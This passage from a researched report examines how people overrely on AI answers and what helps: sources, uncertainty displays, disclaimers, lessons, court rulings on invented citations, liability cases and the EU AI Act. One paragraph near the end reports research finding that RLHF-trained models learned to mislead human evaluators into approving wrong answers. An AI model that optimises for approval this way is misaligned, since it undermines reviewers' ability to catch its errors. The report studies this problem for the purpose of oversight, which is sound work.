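| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

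The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. With sources, people went from doing worse than guessing to doing slightly better, which is an improvement but still leaves them poorly protected.

One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who clicked may have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole gap. The sources were also unusually helpful, because they tended to contain accurate information even when the chatbot's answer was wrong. If a chatbot's error came from a bad website, its link would lead to the same error.

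People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may just have been easier. A system could reveal similar inconsistencies by generating several answers to the same question and showing users where they disagree.

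### Showing how confident the AI is

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 92% of answers that began "I'm completely sure it's" and on none that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". In an experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) found that first-person expressions of doubt reduced overreliance and made people's answers to medical questions more accurate. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty", worked less well.

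A more recent experiment had less encouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw no scores. Everyone could open links or search the web.

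People who saw the shading accepted 88.6% of the right answers and 57.3% of the wrong ones, compared with 82.7% and 51.7% in the control group. These signs of doubt made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed, although the study didn't test this.

The diagram didn't change how often people accepted answers, but it made them check less. People who saw it opened links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But none of the three designs significantly improved accuracy, so the diagram may only have reassured people.

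The scores were part of the problem. Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which the scores were good. The shading also reflected the probability the model had assigned to each word rather than how likely the statement was to be true, so a false statement about a drug could be made up of words with high scores.

Other studies had better results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels helped people match their reliance to whether the AI was right, while visual explanations helped only slightly. People still tended to follow wrong advice. Reliability ratings also helped the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. Confidence signals can therefore help, but developers first need to check that they are lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

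### Three measures compared on the same tasks

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three measures directly. It randomly assigned 400 people to see either ordinary advice from GPT-4o or one of three altered versions. The first added a disclaimer to every piece of advice, reminding people to verify it. The second highlighted the words the model had been least certain about. The third gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer themselves.

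Everyone answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing the advice, which was bad about half the time.

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer. On the logic questions, relying on the AI meant switching to its answer. For the jars, the researchers used several definitions of reliance, ranging from any move towards the AI's estimate to adopting it almost entirely. The table gives their results as rates of overreliance and underreliance. An asterisk marks a significant difference from ordinary advice.

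| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: overreliance | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Logic: underreliance | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars, any move: overreliance | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57%* |
| Jars, any move: underreliance | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33%* |
| Jars, over halfway: overreliance | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45%* |
| Jars, over halfway: underreliance | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |
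| Jars, almost fully: overreliance | 32% | 21%* | 23% | 33% |
| Jars, almost fully: underreliance | 53% | 61% | 70%* | 66% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and the implicit answer cut overreliance by 18 or 19 percentage points, but people also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer reduced both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. Bo and colleagues combined the two measures by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). That was the only significant improvement in 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

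In the jar task, no intervention significantly improved the ratio. The implicit answer reduced overreliance under two of the three definitions, but many people apparently kept their own estimate because they didn't want to finish the AI's calculation. People who saw the implicit answer also spent almost twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw ordinary advice.

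The measures didn't significantly improve the accuracy of final answers on either task. In the logic task, people's first answers were right only 36% of the time, so some of the "overreliance" was people swapping one wrong answer for another. People rated all three altered versions less helpful than ordinary advice, and the highlighted version less accurate too.

The experiment may understate how much design can help. Every participant, including those who got ordinary advice, had to answer before seeing the advice, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The experiment may also understate the disclaimer's value. Because the researchers asked participants not to consult outside sources, a reminder to verify the advice could only make them think again.

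### Making fewer errors

The simplest design measure is to give users fewer wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues point out that developers can make a system base its answers on a verified collection of documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An organisation can also have someone review answers before users see them. Unlike a lesson that makes people suspicious, these measures don't lead users to reject more right answers.

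One objection is that users may become less watchful, as the prevalence effect suggests. But this can cancel the benefit only if the improvement is small. If e is the share of answers that are wrong and a is the share of wrong answers that users accept, then:

accepted errors per answer = e × a

Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and users accept 60% of those, so they accept six errors per 100 answers. If the developer halves the error rate, users will accept at most five, even if they stop checking altogether. In general, if users start out accepting 60% of wrong answers, removing more than 40% of the errors means they will accept fewer errors than before, even if they stop checking.

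This assumes that people keep using the system in the same way. If its better record leads them to ask twice as many questions, or to trust it with drug doses as well as recipes, total harm could still grow. The remaining errors might also be more serious than the ones the developer removed.

A more accurate system doesn't guarantee better decisions, either. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources. Some failures therefore arose in the interaction between people and models, so improving the models' answers to complete, well-written questions might not prevent them.

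### Comparing teaching with design

Bo and colleagues say that earlier studies of language models didn't compare several interventions. Their experiment compared a general warning with two design changes, but it didn't include a lesson for users.

The closest comparisons come from other fields, and their results conflict. Email warnings worked far better than training in the first ETH Zurich phishing trial, but in Skitka's flight simulator a lesson on automation bias reduced commission errors and the "Verify" prompt didn't. The email warnings appeared only on the fake emails, while "Verify" appeared beside every instruction, so whether a prompt singles out the errors may matter more than whether the intervention is teaching or design. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which cognitive forcing improved diagnoses more than education did, but those studies were about doctors' own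 reasoning, not their use of AI advice.

Results from separate experiments give only a rough idea of how the measures compare.

| Measure | Wrong advice followed, without and with it | Right advice followed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | 64% → 43% | Not reported |
| Four-minute lesson on ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | 56% → 49% | 81% → 63% |
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | About 72% → 67% |
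| Links to sources (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| Shading of uncertain words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |
| Disclaimer, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Implicit answer, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the measures, but the table doesn't support the idea that design always beats teaching. Skitka's lesson reduced overreliance by about as much as the best design measure. Only the links and the disclaimer improved both rates, and the disclaimer didn't do so with the jars.

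The stronger case for design is that it reaches people who skip training. A link to a source appears with every answer, whereas employees at UC San Diego Health left most of their training sessions unfinished. But the effects of design changes may also fade, because people can learn to ignore a highlight or click through a delay. Most of the design experiments in the table took less than half an hour, so they can't show whether this happens.

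These experiments also used questions with a right answer, and there is even less evidence on open-ended work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) presents an editor that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. The editor seemed to make people more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tried it, and the study didn't test whether it helped anyone catch an error.

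It is fair to conclude that a developer who can remove an error, or have software catch it, should do that before asking users to look for it. For the errors that remain, teaching and design may work better together. Links help only the people who open them, and a lesson could teach that habit. Bo and colleagues similarly suggest that more training might help people use highlighting better. A trial could test this by giving some people a lesson, some links, some both and some neither, then counting the right and wrong answers each group accepts over several months of ordinary work.

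## Who is held responsible when users trust a wrong answer?

Courts hold lawyers responsible for citing cases that a chatbot invented. A tribunal held an airline responsible when its chatbot misled a customer, and a jury divided the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver assistance between the driver and Tesla. These outcomes fit the idea that whoever could have prevented the error most easily should be responsible, although the courts didn't give that reason. European law instead assigns duties in advance to the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them.

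### Lawyers who cited invented cases

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a document in a New York federal court in March 2023 that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge Castel wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000.

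The lawyer who did the research had practised for about 30 years and testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. A lesson on invented sources would have taught him that it could. But he had also searched for the full text of one of the decisions and couldn't find it, which was a clear sign of trouble, and he knew of free websites where anyone can look up a reported case. His colleague, who signed the document, read it only for style and grammar because he trusted the first lawyer, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

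The two lawyers were penalized for standing by the cases for weeks after the other side said it couldn't find them, not simply for believing a chatbot. Castel wrote that matters would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the other side raised it.

Many people expected the publicity to teach other lawyers to be careful. The blogger Simon Willison hoped the story would "inoculate" them, but two years later he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

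In June 2025, the English High Court gave judgment on two cases in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) and considered what guidance can achieve. In the first case, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing had cited decisions that don't exist. She denied using AI. The court thought she had either used it and lied about it, or deliberately included fake cases.

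In the second case, a businessman claiming £89.4 million had done his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist. One of the fake decisions named the judge dealing with the application.

The professional bodies for barristers and solicitors had been warning about invented cases since late 2023. Sharp concluded that such guidance "on its own is insufficient". The court told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers check AI research, and said that courts would ask at future hearings of this kind whether they had done so. It also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that users can materially reduce the risk by asking a chatbot not to answer when it is unsure, and said that the critical safeguard is to check the output against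 an authoritative source.

Guidance didn't prevent these two failures, but they are weak evidence about how well it works in general. Nobody established that AI was involved in the first case. In the second, a client used the AI, but the guidance was for lawyers. The court also had no reason to hear about lawyers who read the guidance, checked their citations and removed the fake ones.

A Delaware case is more telling because the lawyer knew a lot about AI. He used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the revised version contained invented quotations and false accounts of what courts had decided. He blamed a paralegal's review for not catching them. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) replied that a lawyer can't delegate the duty to make reasonable inquiries, and ordered the firm to explain its AI policy and training.

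Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After the other side pointed out the errors, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 in a ruling that Brinsa dates to 13 November 2026. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* also reports that the court decided not to penalise the firm. If the training was one of the court's reasons, the firm benefited from a programme that hadn't stopped the error.

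People can also rely on AI without deciding to use it. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor in England had cited an invented case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper as understanding that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A course on chatbots might not prepare someone for that unless it also covered search engines.

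### Is the number of cases falling?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. It had gained 117 in the fourth quarter by that date, which would be about 200 for the full quarter at the same pace, although some decisions probably take time to reach the database.

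These figures can't show whether warnings have worked, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others prepared with AI. As Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains, the database covers decisions in which a court discussed the problem and generally found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It doesn't cover all fake citations, or all use of AI in court filings. The count is therefore a product of three things:

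recorded cases = filings prepared with AI × share containing invented material × share of those that a court notices and writes about

The fall from 462 to 376 could result from very different changes in lawyers' behaviour. The figures below are hypothetical, except for the recorded cases.

| | Filings prepared with AI | Share with invented material | Share of these recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
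| First quarter | 100,000 | 1.00% | 46.2% | 462 |
| Third quarter, if people make fewer errors | 150,000 | 0.54% | 46.2% | 376 |
| Third quarter, if courts write about fewer errors | 100,000 | 1.00% | 37.6% | 376 |
| Third quarter, if people make more errors and courts write about far fewer | 150,000 | 1.20% | 20.9% | 376 |

AI use has probably grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use among lawyers and the public grew similarly, the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may have fallen faster than the count. But that wouldn't show that people had become more careful. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

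The same problem affects arguments that warnings have failed. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that awareness and general warnings may be insufficient, since cases keep appearing in such databases. The cases show that warnings don't prevent every error, but they would keep appearing even if warnings had prevented nine errors out of ten.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classifies 64% of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that this doesn't establish which group makes more errors. People without a lawyer may file more documents with AI's help, or judges may be more likely to spot their mistakes. Some entries are only suspected cases of AI use.

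Researchers can count invented citations better in scientific papers, because they can check the references in a whole collection instead of waiting for someone to complain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. The number of such citations rose sharply after language models came into wide use. An audit like this can track the error rate from year to year, but researchers would still need a comparison group to show whether a warning had changed it.

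### When a company answers for its chatbot

Courts expect lawyers to check an AI's answers, but a tribunal in British Columbia didn't expect the same of an airline passenger. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page that the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

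Blanchard and colleagues describe how Air Canada argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline liable for the chatbot's misleading information. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

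Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot's answer, though he could have found the correct information with one click. The chatbot would be of little use if every customer had to check its answers against the rest of the website. The airline knew its own policy and could test the chatbot's answers to common questions about fares.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. It also concerned the deployer, the company that put the chatbot on its website, and the tribunal didn't address what the developer of the underlying technology might owe.

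Blanchard and colleagues conclude from this case and the lawyers' cases that organisations and professionals are responsible for how they verify AI output, not only for disclosing that it might be wrong. That is a reasonable reading, though the decision in *Moffatt* didn't depend on a disclaimer. They also point out that a company may warn about errors while advertising the same system as reliable, which could cancel out the warning. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began Operation AI Comply, a campaign against allegedly deceptive claims about what AI products can do.

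### Drivers who trusted Autopilot

Driver assistance raises the same issue with more at stake. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Tesla told drivers this, and the car checked their attention mainly by detecting whether they applied force to the steering wheel.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found these controls inadequate. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add alerts and other controls through a software update. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak given how freely they could use Autopilot. It linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because updated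 cars had continued to crash.

Many of the drivers ignored their instructions, but NHTSA treated this as "foreseeable misuse" that the manufacturer should have designed for. Older research on automation bias would suggest a similar view, since people told to check an aid that usually works often don't.

A jury in Miami considered one such crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside, killing her and seriously injuring him. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had overstated what it could do.

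On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla owed its share of these plus $200 million in punitive damages:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The jury blamed the driver for most of the harm but still gave Tesla a strong financial reason to change its product. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

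The Tesla verdict doesn't show how juries will treat chatbots. A bystander killed by a car never chose to trust it, whereas people harmed by a chatbot's advice often sought that advice. Physical injury is also easier to trace to its cause than a bad decision is. But chatbot providers can monitor attention somewhat as Tesla can, by recording whether users open linked sources. They could use those records to slow down a user who is about to send a document full of citations they have never opened.

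### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties before anything goes wrong. Three of its articles bear directly on overreliance.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff and others who operate AI for them know enough about it |
| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
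| 26, deployers' duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 4 requires providers and deployers to teach only the people who work for them. It doesn't cover an airline passenger, or a farmer like Wu who uses an app on his own behalf. It also lets organisations decide what to teach.

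Articles 14 and 26 apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A general chatbot that a lawyer uses to draft a brief usually isn't high-risk, although the Act's list of high-risk systems does include those intended to help judges research and apply the law.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets overseers stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. Skitka's lesson on automation bias showed that awareness helps only to a degree, so the article's other requirements, such as making it possible to interpret and override the output, may do more good. An overseer can meet the awareness requirement and still miss most errors, and for most high-risk systems the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

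Article 26 at least requires more than training. An employee who has taken a course but has no authority to reject the system's recommendation, or has only 20 seconds to consider it, doesn't have the support the article requires.

The dates for these duties have been in dispute. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for Articles 14 and 26. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It would also replace the Article 4 duty on companies with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy.

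A proposal has no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they can amend it first. Companies' obligations in December 2026 therefore depend on the version in the EU's Official Journal. Articles 14 and 26 apply unless a postponement took effect before 2 August 2026. Article 4 applies in its original form unless the adopted text changed it.

Delaying Article 14 would probably matter more than weakening Article 4. There is little evidence that general AI courses reduce overreliance, so some companies could drop them without much loss of protection. Article 14 requires providers to design for human error, and postponing it leaves users to do more to prevent those errors themselves.

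### Does human oversight protect people or shift the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that making a person responsible for catching a machine's errors can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on oversight that, according to the evidence, people can't reliably provide. Such a policy can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the official who supervises it. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

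Green's factual premise is well supported, but oversight can still be useful. People in the experiments on automation bias caught some errors, and a partial safeguard helps if everyone knows how limited it is. The danger is using the overseer as a reason to accept a worse system. Green's argument also concerns government decisions about people who usually can't go elsewhere, so it applies less directly to someone who chooses to use a chatbot.

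In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, operators received much of the blame although they had limited control over, or understanding of, what the automation was doing.

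The recent cases only partly fit this account. The jury assigned McGee two thirds of the fault but also held Tesla partly responsible. In Delaware, the nearest human was arguably the paralegal, but the judge held the lawyer who signed responsible. The English court asked the regulator to look into both the junior barrister's conduct and how her chambers had supervised her. In *Mata*, the lawyer had far more control than Elish's operators, because he could have left out a case he couldn't find.

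Her argument seems stronger for the companies that never appeared in these proceedings. None of the lawyers' cases addressed whether the AI tool's provider should have stopped it from inventing decisions. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, makes the related complaint that companies free themselves of the obligation to give correct medical advice when they leave users to judge whether it is right.

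### The case for professional duty and the limits of foresight

The main argument on the other side is that experts can check AI output and clients pay them to do so. Sharp compares a lawyer who relies on AI research to one who relies on a trainee's work, and neither lawyer can blame the AI or the trainee. The barrister in *Ayinde* could have searched the National Archives' free website or visited a law library, and excusing her would have rewarded her for not checking.

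This argument is weaker when users have no good way to check an answer. A user can look up a citation in a database, but a doctor often has no equivalent source for checking a diagnosis. Doctors in Pakistan who had AI training did much worse when the advice they received contained errors. A professional duty to check still makes sense for doctors, but it can't require them to catch every error.

It also doesn't help people without professional training. The appendix to *Ayinde* describes a taxpayer, Mrs Harber, who gave a tribunal nine decisions that turned out to be fake. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them. She hadn't known about the free websites where she could have looked them up.

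Providers can argue that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system. The maker of a chatbot doesn't know that one user is about to spray a sesame crop and another is writing to a judge. If the maker were liable for every consequence, it might make the chatbot refuse many useful requests, which would force underreliance on everyone.

But this argument weakens as a failure becomes familiar. In 2022, a provider might not have expected lawyers to file invented cases, but after more than 2,000 court decisions, it has little reason to be surprised. The argument is also weaker when a company sells a system for a particular purpose. A company that offers a herbicide advice app can foresee that farmers will follow its advice, and can check each recommendation against a list of the crops that a product damages.

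### Who can prevent the error at least cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between such arguments in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. For AI errors, the relevant figure is:

cost per error prevented = cost of the precaution ÷ number of errors it prevents

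Suppose one in 200 citations from a legal research tool is to an invented case, and a lawyer takes one minute to look up a citation. Lawyers then spend an average of 200 minutes checking for each fake they find. The provider could instead build software that looks up every citation automatically, which would take its staff 5,000 hours a year. If each lawyer uses 100 citations a year and both methods catch every fake, the software takes less total working time when more than 3,000 lawyers use the tool.

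| Lawyers using the tool | Invented citations a year | Lawyers' time per fake caught | Provider's time per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.3 hours | 1 hour |
| 100 | 50 | 3.3 hours | 100 hours |

The large provider should do the checking, while the small one should probably leave it to its customers or buy checking software. Free tools change the costs again. Hicks describes some built by the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that check AI's legal work against real court records.

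The answer also depends on the type of error. Automatic lookup wouldn't have solved the remaining problem in Delaware, where the descriptions were still false after the quotation marks were removed. A lawyer who reads every case will find any fakes anyway, so the software mainly protects the clients of lawyers who don't, and people who represent themselves, like Mrs Harber.

The test mostly supports the results in the other cases. Air Canada could correct its chatbot once for all passengers. McGee could have avoided the crash with almost no effort by watching the road, but Tesla knew that some drivers wouldn't do so and could improve the attention controls in every car. When both parties can take easy precautions, dividing the fault gives each a reason to act. Drivers might be less careful if the manufacturer bore all the fault, and the manufacturer would have little reason to fix a known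 weakness if it bore none.

Green's proposal does well on this test when many officials use the same system, because an agency can study the system's errors once instead of relying on each official to notice them. It does less well for a general chatbot, whose errors vary with what each person asks. The professional-duty argument does best when checking is quick and requires expertise the provider lacks.

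The test is weak here because it requires knowing how many errors each precaution prevents. A warning is the cheapest precaution to issue, so it will look like the best choice to anyone who assumes that it works. But if it prevents almost no errors, it can cost more per error prevented than a much more expensive change to the system. The test is also based on efficiency, not fairness. It might assign a loss to a self-employed farmer who could have phoned an expert, even though the company that gave the advice could bear it far more easily.

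## Can user education count as a layer of oversight?

User education could count as a layer of oversight if someone had measured how many errors it stops that would otherwise get through. Nobody seems to have done this for people doing their ordinary work after an AI course. Until someone does, an organisation can reasonably teach its staff about AI errors, but it shouldn't drop another safeguard because of that training.

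Many organisations already depend on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Safety engineers call using several safeguards together "defence in depth". They often picture each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, with an accident happening only when the holes in all the slices line up. User education can therefore be a useful layer even if users still miss many errors. But anyone who relies on it needs to know roughly how often users miss errors, and which kinds.

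### What a safeguard must show

| Requirement | How to measure it | What is known about teaching users about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It catches errors | Share of wrong answers that users catch, with and without the teaching | A few small trials with mixed results |
| The effect lasts | The same comparison months later | Almost nothing beyond a few days |
| It covers the people and errors that matter | Results for everyone assigned to the course, and for the most harmful errors | Very little |
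| False alarms are tolerable | Share of right answers that users reject | It rose sharply in one small trial, and most studies don't report it |
| It doesn't fail where other safeguards fail | Share of errors caught among those that other safeguards missed | Apparently nothing |

The catch rate among taught users should be compared with the rate among untaught users, because people catch some errors without any teaching. In Puppart and Aru's trial, pupils who had no lesson still rejected 44% of ChatGPT's wrong answers.

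An average catch rate can also hide the errors that matter. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that students spot obvious mistakes in familiar subjects but miss subtle ones in unfamiliar subjects, where they need help most. The finding is based on the students' own accounts, which can't include errors they never noticed, so the real gap may be wider.

### How many errors get through?

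Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. After a lesson, the share of wrong answers that users accept falls from 56% to 49%, but the share of right answers they reject rises from 19.1% to 36.8%. These rates are only illustrative because they come from Puppart and Aru's small trial, in which half the answers were wrong.

Users therefore accept 50 × 0.56 = 28 wrong answers before the lesson and 50 × 0.49 = 24.5 after it. If the developer instead halves the number of wrong answers and nobody gets a lesson, users accept 25 × 0.56 = 14.

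| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 28 of 50 | 181 of 950 |
| Lesson only | 24.5 of 50 | 350 of 950 |
| Half as many errors, no lesson | 14 of 25 | 186 of 975 |
| Both | 12.3 of 25 | 359 of 975 |

The lesson stops 3.5 errors, an eighth of those that untaught users let through. To stop as many errors as halving the AI's error rate would, it would have to cut the share of wrong answers that users accept from 56% to 28%. The lesson also makes users reject about 168 more right answers. If replacing each one takes three minutes, users do more than eight hours of extra work to stop three or four errors. That might be worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for routine emails.

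The figure of 14 assumes that users stay as careful when the assistant improves. In Lijo's model, a worker weighs checking time against the harm from errors. The worker lets errors through at a constant rate, here 28 per 1,000, until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. Halving the assistant's error rate brings it down to 25 per 1,000, so the worker would stop checking and all 25 errors would get through. Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, which did check more when told that drafts contained more errors, but he has no new data on people. Even if the model is right, the better assistant does about as well as the lesson, and a worker who has stopped checking doesn't reject any right answers.

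### When safeguards fail together

Now suppose that the organisation adds software that catches 70% of the wrong answers, leaving 15. It is tempting to multiply 15 by 0.49 and conclude that about seven errors will get past users who have had the lesson. But the correct calculation is:

share that passes both checks = share that passes the software × share of those remaining errors that users accept

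The two calculations agree only if the errors that the software misses are no harder for users to spot than the rest. Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle, and that the software catches 27 of the obvious ones and 8 of the subtle ones. If the lesson helps users only with obvious errors, it can help with at most 3 of the 15 that the software misses.

| Errors that get through | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
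|---|---|---|---|
| No software, before the lesson | 12.5 | 15.5 | 28 |
| No software, after the lesson | 9 | 15.5 | 24.5 |
| Software, before the lesson | 1.25 | 9.3 | 10.55 |
| Software, after the lesson | 0.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |

About ten errors get through instead of seven. The lesson now stops only about a third of an error per 1,000 answers, because the software already catches most of the errors the lesson helps users spot. A lesson that stopped 3.5 subtle errors without the software would still stop about two with it. So an organisation should find out what its software misses before deciding what to teach.

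One reason to expect such overlap is that developers often train language models by rewarding answers that people approve of, which can favour errors that people don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers. After this kind of training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task. The size of the effect may differ in newer models, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure could make the remaining errors harder and harder for reviewers to spot.

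Successive human checks can fail together too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American case in which a lawyer cited court decisions without noticing they were invented, and the trial court then relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. In software, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

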